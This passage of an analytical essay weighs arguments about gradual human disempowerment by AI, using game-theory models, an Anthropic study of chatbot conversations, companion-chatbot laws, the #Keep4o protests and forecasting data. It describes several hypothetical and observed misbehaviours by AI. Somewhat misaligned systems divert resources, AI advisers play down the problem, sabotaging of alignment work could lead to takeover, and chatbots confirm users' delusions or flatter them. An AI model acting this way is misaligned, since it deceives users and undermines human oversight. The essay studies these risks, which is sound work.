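Competition could be a better explanation. A defender of the paper imagined two teams of people and AI systems, where only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people tell theirs to do the same while keeping them in charge. The defender expects Team A to win, but expects its people to have lost control by then.

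A critic replied that B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and let its people decide later how to use it. Keeping them alive in the meantime would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs around 1 per cent of world output, so the condition would put B at almost no disadvantage. Much depends on whether loyalty sets a team back once or permanently. A month's delay might lose one close race, but a permanent handicap, like the 5-point gap in the illustration, eventually decides the outcome however small it is.

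The powerful might also give up control knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that a ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleases afterward. Rivals who refused such bargains might fall behind before the hundred years ended.

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI systems do what their developers want and handle conflicting wishes reasonably well. He grants that it would disappear if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

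Davidson then tried to strengthen the scenario. His version has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. They spend a small share of resources on what their users want and the rest, eventually more than 99 per cent, on things of no value to anybody. People excuse this by coming to believe that AI systems deserve to follow their own preferences or that the distant future doesn't matter, and they choose AI advisers that play down the problem. A minority invests sensibly and keeps some control, but its share shrinks. Leaders don't stop the process, because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and none expects to die from it.

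Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks the scenario is unlikely, partly because somewhat misaligned AI systems may not stay that way. Millions of them would be available to work on alignment, and they might either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would make the danger an ordinary AI takeover. For worlds in which researchers have solved alignment technically, he guesses that a loss of power by all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The number comes from a couple of days' thought and is too rough to rely on, but the ranking seems right. The incentives already seen in rentier states are enough to concentrate power, but for all humans to lose power, the people who had gained it would also have to lose it.

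This should reassure the few dozen people at the top more than anyone else. The brother in the imagined town couldn't find out who decides the school's curriculum. He would have no more say in it if that person turned out to be a company's founder.

### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares human control over such a system to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, people who delegate well get more of what they want, just as a patient does by letting a surgeon operate.

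He is probably right about many decisions. Nobody on the town council needs to schedule the clinic's appointments, and insisting on it would bring back the six-week waits. A patient can also recognise a bad result and find another surgeon. The case for delegating is weaker where people can't judge the result or take the decision back.

The comparison to a child is less reassuring than Davidson intends. Parents decide for a ten-year-old because they love him, other adults will usually step in if his parents mistreat him, and he will grow up. Citizens who handed their government to an AI would be relying only on its love for them, or on the software equivalent of love.

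It also matters whose wishes the AI follows. A system perfectly aligned with a general would carry out even orders that a soldier would refuse. Better alignment therefore makes it less likely that all humans lose control, but could make it easier for a few of them to rule the rest. Davidson proposes giving everyone an AI that represents their own political interests. That would help citizens understand a law or spot a bad deal. But representatives need something to bargain with, and even an AI that argued very well for people without votes, shares or useful work could consistently lose.

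## Whether people would notice the change and stop it

Davidson suggests that researchers can leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until it begins. If an AI system or a general seizes power, people may learn of the danger too late, and a powerful opponent will be working to defeat them. If people lost influence slowly, researchers would have years to study the problem as it happened, with better AI to help. And if everyone stood to lose everything, they would all have a very strong reason to stop it.

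Pessimists can accept that people will notice the change but doubt that noticing is enough to stop it, because each step benefits whoever takes it, and because strikes, taxes and votes become less effective as the change proceeds. The council in the imagined town might have predicted ten years ahead that it would run out of teachers, but each school would still have saved money by buying AI tutors.

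### Why foresight may not be enough

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In the model, firms sell to the same customers, who include one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, so every firm loses some sales.

Suppose two firms each make a profit of 20 (the figures are invented). A firm that replaces its staff saves 6 but reduces the two firms' combined sales by 10, and each firm bears half of that loss.

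| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its staff | A earns 20, B earns 20 | A earns 15, B earns 21 |
| Firm A replaces its staff | A earns 21, B earns 15 | A earns 16, B earns 16 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by replacing its staff, and the same is true for B. Both therefore replace their staff and end up with 16, although they could have had 20, and their workers lose their jobs. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it happens even though both owners foresaw the result and neither made a mistake.

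With $N$ firms, let $s$ be the saving and $\ell$ the total loss of sales when one firm replaces its staff. Replacing them pays for each firm, but leaves the firms as a group worse off, whenever

$$\frac{\ell}{N} < s < \ell.$$

More competition makes this worse. With ten firms, each would bear only 1 of the 10 it destroyed. A monopolist would bear all 10, so it would keep its staff.

Some popular remedies don't change the firms' choice in this model. A basic income adds the same amount to every figure in the table, and a tax on profits shrinks them all in proportion, so each firm still earns more by replacing its staff. A tax of 5 on replacing staff would work, because 5 is the loss that each firm imposes on the other. If B kept its staff, A would then earn 16 by replacing its own and 20 by keeping them. If B replaced its staff, A would earn 11 by replacing its own and 15 by keeping them.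 But the state would have to levy that tax, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will keep serving people's interests.

The result depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they find better-paid jobs, each firm's automation brings its rivals new customers, and firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting income losses.

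Their firms also choose only once. Davidson expects the leaders of the main states and AI companies to face such choices again and again, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each firm in the example keeps its staff for as long as the other does, and otherwise replaces them for good. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 1 this year and loses 4 in every later year. If it values next year's profit at $\delta$ times this year's, keeping its staff pays when

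$$1 \le \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.2.$$

Almost any owner who cares about next year would pass that test. Two firms could therefore hold back without a tax, and perhaps twenty AI companies could too. A thousand firms would find it much harder, because nobody can watch them all and few would believe that the other 999 would ruin themselves to punish one cheat. Davidson's reply is more convincing for the heads of AI companies than for schools, clinics and shops.

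Schools can fall into the same trap without losing students, because each school that buys AI tutors worsens the teacher shortage for the others.

Parents who want to prevent this face a similar problem. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies two older theories of group behaviour, by the economists Mancur Olson and Thomas Schelling, to delegating work to AI. Olson argued that members of a large group tend to leave the effort to others because they share in the benefit anyway. Schelling argued that people often join in only once enough others have, and that the number required varies from person to person.

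A hundred parents might dislike their town's AI tutors but differ in how many others must complain before they do. One will complain alone, another needs one person to have complained first, another needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine, so all hundred end up complaining to the council. If the parent who needed only one other moves away, the first parent complains alone because nobody else's threshold is met. The council then concludes that the town is happy with its tutors, although the ninety-nine remaining parents still dislike them. Silence is therefore poor evidence that people haven't noticed a change, and a small event could end the silence abruptly, as in Jedlička's social singularity.

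### What people notice in their own conversations

People may also fail to recognise a harm, particularly if it feels like help. In *Who's in Charge?*, released in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic looked for such harms in conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They worked with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

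They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth above nature when she doesn't really believe that, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who uses GPS and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered.

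The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Clio, a system in which AI models read and rate the conversations and summarise similar ones. A small model first discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

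A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies were following him or that he was a prophet. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

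The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, a user had acted on the chatbot's instructions in a way that seemed to go against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

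In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret. A false belief, such as one about spies, is harder for a user to notice than a message to a former girlfriend that went badly.

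This is a problem for Davidson's view, because people can correct only the harms they recognise. It also matters for companies that train their systems on users' ratings. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts, designed to elicit disempowering replies, to test a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

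Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential rose in the conversations that users rated, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of it. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it happened over several months. The researchers don't settle on a cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models also make fewer simple errors, so complaints about those errors may have become a smaller part of the sample.

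The study tests the pessimists' argument only indirectly. It measures whether a chatbot misleads individual people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence over whole institutions, which could happen even if nobody held a false belief.

### Strikes, letters and laws

Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of implicit control.

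Employees of AI companies have similar leverage for now. In July 2026 some of them signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that signatories had to prove where they worked. Such a letter matters mainly because the companies would struggle to replace the people who sign it. If Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, as the company reports, replacing them may not stay difficult for long.

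American states have acted mostly on AI companions. New York's first law on them took effect in November 2025. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that companies must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis centre. Governor Kathy Hochul connected the law to loneliness and the risk of "poor social development" among young people. Jones Walker's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025) explains that a similar Californian law, which took effect in January 2026, lets people sue if a violation injures them. The reminders do little about attachment, since most users already know they are talking to software.

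Newer laws go much further for children. California's "Adam's Law", signed in September 2026, sets default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. It also turns off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

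In October 2026 Hochul signed a second New York law, which takes effect in January 2027. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that the law bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot that claims to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, uses flattery, or encourages secrecy. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Hochul as saying minors will no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

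This is good evidence for Davidson's view. Within a year of telling a teenager that her friend was software, New York forbade the software to act as her friend. California legislators also passed their first law despite heavy opposition. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's AI bills, according to an advocacy group cited in The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

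But legislators were responding to unusually clear harms. Parents had sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and reports described chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. A town that gradually stopped employing teachers would not prompt lawsuits like these. The strictest rules also apply only to children. For an adult who confides only in a chatbot, New York requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

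The new rules may also be hard to enforce. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that New York's second law bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a child she has done well on her fractions might be flattering her or giving her accurate feedback.

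Evidence of whether these laws work will take time to gather. California's 2025 law doesn't require annual reports from companies until July 2027. Those reports will include the number of referrals to crisis services and descriptions of safety procedures, but no data on whether teenagers see more of their friends. New York's age limit may be more informative because it allows comparisons by age.

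### Protests to keep a chatbot

Some of the fastest public campaigns about AI have supported it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for over a year, with GPT-5. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and protests, many under #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

Lai (2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai thinks the forced change turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the data can show only that the two kinds of complaint occurred together.

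OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT with two weeks' notice. The protest was larger than the one in August, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship with it, and 28 per cent said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only about 2 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

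OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. In August the company had responded to paying customers who said they needed more time and preferred the old model's warmth. By February most users had moved on, and the rest had little leverage.

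The protesters lost GPT-4o, but OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped its next two models, which gained more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o had also drawn criticism for being so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic. Some users thus fought for a quality that critics considered a fault, much as users in *Who's in Charge?* gave high ratings to conversations that might have misled them.

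The retirement shows that a company can withdraw a chatbot that people love, at least when it offers them another. A government that wanted people to use AI companions less would offer no replacement. It would also affect far more than 0.1 per cent of users, many of them voters.

### Slowing the trend or changing it

So far these responses have changed particular products without visibly slowing the spread of AI. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about twelvefold between November 2023 and December 2026, a period that includes every law and protest described here. But most of the laws aim to make chatbots safer for children rather than reduce how many people use them. California's daily limit is an exception, and it could reduce use substantially if parents leave it on.

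To change the trend, people would have to give up something that works in order to keep a human role. A town might keep its teachers even after AI tutors had produced better exam results, or a government might tax firms that replace staff with cheaper software. The writers came closest to doing this, but they were defending their own jobs. It is harder to find customers or voters who have accepted a higher price or a longer wait to protect someone else's job.

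This record is too short to refute Davidson. Most of the harms he expects people to respond to haven't happened yet, and we can't expect a country to reverse a loss of influence it hasn't suffered. The laws on AI companions also became stricter quickly once the harm was clear.

His advice to wait is harder to defend. The writers could withhold their labour, the #Keep4o users of August 2025 could cancel their subscriptions, and the parents could take their case to court. If the pessimists are even partly right, people will have less of this leverage by the time a slow harm becomes obvious. Some precautions also cost much less now than they would later, such as keeping a town's teacher training college open while its schools try out AI tutors.

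## When a scenario of this kind deserves to be taken seriously

A town that keeps its teacher training college open while its schools try out AI tutors pays every year to prevent a teacher shortage that may never come. Before spending the money, the council could fairly ask how strong the case for the danger has to be. If it waits for proof, the town will already have run out of teachers, but it can't afford to guard against every future that someone can describe.

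### Four grades of possibility

A future is conceivable if someone can describe it without contradiction. Bostrom's rich society in which nobody is conscious is probably conceivable. A future is consistent with present knowledge if it fits everything people know. Agents running the town's court for decades may be consistent in this sense, since no known fact rules it out. Every group of agents so far, however, has relied on people. A future has a known mechanism if people have observed the process that would produce it, at least on a smaller scale. For example, they have seen oil revenue free governments from depending on taxpayers. A future is probable only if it remains likely after accounting for everything that might prevent it.

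In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), a paper mainly about climate change, the philosopher Gregor Betz explains why the lower grades need care. He considers which futures scientists should call possible when they can't give reliable probabilities. If they accept only futures they have shown to fit with what they know, they can miss surprises that nobody has checked yet. If they accept any future that nobody has ruled out, the worst case becomes as bad as anyone can imagine. Betz recommends keeping two lists, one of futures that scientists have shown to be possible and one of futures that somebody has described but nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

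Complete displacement belongs on the second list for now. Each part of the scenario may be possible even if all the parts can't happen together. A town could lose its teachers, its parents could hate the tutors, and those parents could keep an effective vote, but it is hard to see how all three could be true at once. Jedlička complains that the forecasts leave out resistance, which amounts to saying that nobody has checked whether the parts are compatible.

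A precaution is worth its cost $c$ if

$$c < \Delta p \times L,$$

where $L$ is the loss it guards against and $\Delta p$ is how much it lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose the college costs $1 million a year and running out of teachers would cost the town $200 million. Keeping it open then pays if each year's spending lowers the chance of running out by more than half a percentage point.

Often nobody can estimate $\Delta p$, and Betz warns that the usual rules for rational decisions are then hard to apply. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because any reduction in risk would then justify any sacrifice, and an opponent could justify the reverse policy by imagining an infinite loss from going without AI.

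A rougher rule is to match the response to the scenario's grade. A merely conceivable future justifies enough work to find out whether it fits what people know. If it does, research into possible mechanisms makes sense. A known mechanism justifies monitoring and modest precautions that are easy to undo, as in the college example. A measure as burdensome as a national ban on AI tutors should require evidence that the danger is fairly probable, because the ban would certainly harm pupils who learn well from them. If the loss would be permanent, less evidence is enough, since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But permanence can't be assumed. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a transfer of authority to AI, an erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way back each need a separate argument.

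### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In his 2007 essay *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised how debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement often turn remote possibilities into present concerns. Suppose a writer says that if implants ever let people read one another's thoughts, then society must decide who may have them. The first half of the sentence describes a remote possibility, but by the end of the second half the reader is worrying about the rules for such implants and has forgotten that nobody knows how to build them. Nordmann objected to devoting ethical concern, which he considered scarce, to incredible futures while current developments need attention. He did not object to thinking about the future in general.

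The same mistake is easy to make when reading about displacement. Kulveit and colleagues state that they assume AI systems will compete with people in almost every role, but a reader can easily forget this while reading their discussion of how a state might treat citizens it no longer needs. Similarly, an imagined town starts to feel real after enough details about its clinic and its judge. These scenarios can distract from present problems, such as nurses having seven minutes for each patient and tenants facing eviction without a lawyer.

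The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in her 2008 paper *Ethics, Speculation, and Values*. She pointed out that anyone who wants to exclude speculative topics must also predict the future, to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to discuss. She also thought that society would be unprepared for new technologies if ethicists waited for them to arrive. In her view, people should focus on whatever matters most, which may include an unlikely disaster.

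Her reply holds up in one respect, since a chatbot that millions of people confide in would have been a speculative topic in 2007 and is now real. But one speculation coming true doesn't justify the others, and people who choose topics by importance can still be misled if they judge importance by how bad the imagined outcome is.

Whether attention is scarce in the way Nordmann feared can be partly tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, whose days in session are limited, or about how philosophers spend their time.

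Nordmann's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policy and weakest against research. It also suggests repeating the "if" beside every consequence and asking what follows if the condition is only partly met. For example, if AI systems become excellent tutors but remain poor at running schools, the town has fewer teachers, but someone there can still change the curriculum.

### Multiplying the premises

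An argument with several steps is weaker than any of its steps. If six claims are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance that all six are true is $p^6$. Even if each claim seems very likely, at 0.9, that chance is only about one half. The table also gives the lowest and highest possible chances if the claims are not independent.

| Probability of each claim | All six, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
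|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 |

People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned a thousand people than to a flood drowning a thousand people somewhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, because every such flood is also a flood in North America. The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to picture. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which blackouts on three continents are followed by a market crash and riots, is likewise easier to believe in than an unexplained collapse, but each added event makes that exact sequence less likely.

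A defender of the scenarios can answer that the claims are not independent. If AI systems really can do almost any job, it becomes more likely that states will need their citizens less and that companies will have fewer human customers. Suppose the first claim has a probability of 0.6, and each of the other five has a probability of 0.9 if the earlier ones are true. The chance of all six is then

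$$0.6 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.35,$$

which is about seven and a half times the figure for six independent claims at 0.6.

Judging a scenario also requires knowing which claims its argument depends on. Kulveit and colleagues make six, but people could lose influence even if AI systems were no better than people at pursuing bad incentives, and even if drift in the economy never spread to the state. The last of the six is closer to a conclusion than a premise. The argument also depends on an assumption that isn't among the six, that AI will compete with people in nearly every role. Giving each of the six claims a probability of 0.8 and multiplying them to get a 26 per cent chance of disaster is therefore probably the wrong calculation.

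Several routes may also lead to the same end. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27.$$

However, routes can depend on the same condition. Suppose all three need AI that can do nearly every job, there is a 50 per cent chance that such AI is developed, and each route has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if it is. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls slightly, to 24 per cent. Adding more such routes can never raise that chance above 50 per cent.

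Sienicki and Sienicki decline to multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one estimate for all routes, because different routes depend on different factors. They add that blocking one route may leave others open. This is sensible, but it means readers can't use their analysis to judge how worried to be.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with their supporting premises, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. A typical chain of reasoning had five premises. Speakers seldom defended a conclusion with more than one line of argument, since only 6.1 per cent of conclusions rested on more than one chain, though different speakers may have reached the same conclusion in different ways. About three-quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise, so a listener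 who multiplies the probabilities of only the stated premises will overestimate how likely the argument is to hold.

### The internet and television

Earlier technologies offer another way to judge a forecast, but the most obvious precedents point in opposite directions.

In the mid-1990s, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave computers and internet access to households in Pittsburgh. They followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online and published the results in 1998 as *Internet Paradox*. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer friends and feel somewhat lonelier and more depressed. The effects were small, and the study had no comparison group without internet access.

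In a follow-up published in 2002, Kraut and colleagues found that most of the harm to the original participants had gone. They also studied a new group of people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Among them, internet use was generally associated with more social contact and better well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of support gained most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse. The Character.AI study found a similar division among chatbot users.

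Someone who had extrapolated from the 1998 results would have predicted a decline that didn't happen in these households. The participants may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet may have become more useful for seeing friends as more of them joined.

Television is a less comforting precedent. About one American household in ten had a set in 1950, and about nine in ten had one by the end of the decade. In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam argues that television kept people at home and so reduced attendance at clubs, public meetings and dinner parties. He guesses that television and other electronic entertainment account for perhaps a quarter of the decline in civic life. Much of his evidence is that heavy viewers take part less, but they might have stayed at home anyway. A Canadian study led by the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams provides stronger evidence. Her team compared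 a town that had no television reception until 1973 with similar towns that already had it. After television arrived, the first town's residents took part in fewer community activities.

AI companions, like television, don't bring people closer together as more of them use it. The internet became more sociable as people's friends joined it, but when two sisters each get a chatbot, each can spend a pleasant evening alone. General-purpose assistants also save people from having to ask one another for small favours, which television never did.

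Unlike television, AI can respond. A company could design a chatbot to help someone rehearse a difficult call or suggest that she ring her sister. Companies can also change a chatbot so that it draws people away from each other. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) analyzed 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Findings about one year's chatbots, favorable or not, may therefore become outdated quickly, as the 1998 findings did.

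The length of a study also matters. Kraut's early result faded within a few years, but Putnam thought the largest losses came as younger generations replaced those who had grown up without television. A five-year study of AI companions could miss such a slow effect. Neither precedent helps much with the fear that institutions will stop needing people, because television did not do the work of officials such as tax inspectors.

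### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert among 339 expected AI to provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults by 2030, about two and a half times the share at the time. The experts' median forecast for 2040 was 30 per cent.

That implies a starting level of about 6 per cent, which may be too high. In a survey for the steering experiment, 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Pew's figures for American adults were also low. If the true starting level is 4 per cent, use would have to grow almost fourfold to reach 15 per cent by 2030. Even if the forecast proved accurate, we would not know whether these people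 saw less of their friends.

In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68.4 per cent of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as did 66.7 per cent of the public and 50.9 per cent of superforecasters. Most of the experts still expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States overall, and nearly three-quarters thought it would make people better at solving problems.

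If 68.4 per cent of experts expect a decline, each of them might still think it only slightly more likely than not, so the figure shouldn't be read as the probability of a decline. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, made a similar complaint about the panel's scenarios for AI progress. The institute asked respondents what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is almost certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose the slow scenario would answer 30, even though she may think that scenario has almost no chance of winning.

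The experts may also know less about friendship than about software, and even their software forecasts may be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey had closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on what the forecaster values. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether gradually or through a sudden takeover. He said that if he valued a future of flourishing competition between unfamiliar beings, his figure would be 5 or 10 per cent. Most of his estimate therefore depends on a value judgement that Sutton would reject, and the two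 could agree on everything that will happen this century and still give very different probabilities of disaster.

Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions play an especially large part in disputes about AI and relationships. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and asked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 26 per cent of those about relationships. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, credits AI companions with reducing loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is what people want when they want company, a disagreement that a better forecast of loneliness would not settle.

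### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several measures as AI spreads, including AI's share of GDP, the share of company decisions AI makes, the extent of relationships between people and AI, and the complexity of legislation. All of these could rise without people losing influence. Calculators, for example, do nearly all the world's arithmetic, and people haven't lost influence to them. The measures are informative only when combined with a measure of what people can still do or change.

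Duvenaud admits that measuring whether a group can still get what it wants is very hard. Researchers must define what the group wants and estimate what would have happened if it had wanted something else. He said in the interview that Deger Turan, his co-author and the head of the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030 and threats to American democracy. None had that name, though the ones on the spread of AI and American democracy cover some of the same topics.

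*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. The measure could help show whether a few companies were gaining at everybody else's expense. It is less suited to a future in which the companies' own directors lose control, because it compares groups of people with one another.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form,

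$$D_t = V_{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t],$$

where $V_{\text{alone}}$ is how well she could have done with no adviser, and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is how well she can expect to do at time $t$ after relying on one. Both use the goals she had at the start. A positive score means that the adviser has left her worse off by her own original standards, even if she is now perfectly happy. This would help with the couple who confide only in chatbots, whose wishes may have changed along with their habits. But the paper leaves for later work the case in which the adviser changes what she wants, and nobody can observe how she would have fared alone.

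Lists of striking events are easier to compile but harder to interpret. One of Kulveit's co-authors listed Diella, Albania's AI minister, first in a *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* of warning signs. Diella seems to have held the title while officials made the decisions, so it would have been a false alarm by any measure of who decides.

Researchers also need a baseline. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning depends on society being well enough aligned today to notice and correct its mistakes. If it isn't, a low reading in 2035 might reflect a weakness that already exists. Perlman's question about real courts and universities applies here too.

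The table lists what might count as evidence for and against the scenarios. The first four rows use the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The last row is based on Sienicki and Sienicki's point that people remain empowered as long as they have a realistic way back.

| What to measure | Reading that would support the scenarios | Reading that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | It rises while labour's share falls far below today's 60 per cent and stays there | It rises while labour's share holds steady |
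| Decisions made by AI | Managers and officials approve nearly everything, including errors planted as a test | They catch most planted errors and overrule the system when they should |
| Relationships with AI | Daily use grows, and people name fewer humans they would turn to for help | Daily use grows, and people name as many humans as before |
| Complexity of legislation | Legislators can't explain new laws without AI | Laws get longer, but legislators can still explain and amend them |
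| Ability to go back | Towns and firms that try to stop using AI find that they can't | They go back to using people at a bearable cost |

Forecasts exist for part of the first row. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Metaculus forecasts of a possible fall in total American employment by 2035, which differ sharply from official projections. Such a fall would be a warning, but citizens who still controlled how their government spent the proceeds would keep much of their influence even after losing their wages.

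Governments could also make some indicators look better than they should. If a law required a human to make every decision, officials could sign whatever the software proposed, and AI's recorded share of decisions would drop to zero. Results from tests that plant errors in the drafts are harder to fake, because an official who doesn't read the drafts won't find the errors.

A town could test the last row by switching off its AI tutors for two weeks every year and having people teach the classes. The first attempt might be chaotic just because it was the first. If each later attempt went worse than the one before, the town would be losing its ability to return to human teaching, and the council would find out while it still had some teachers.
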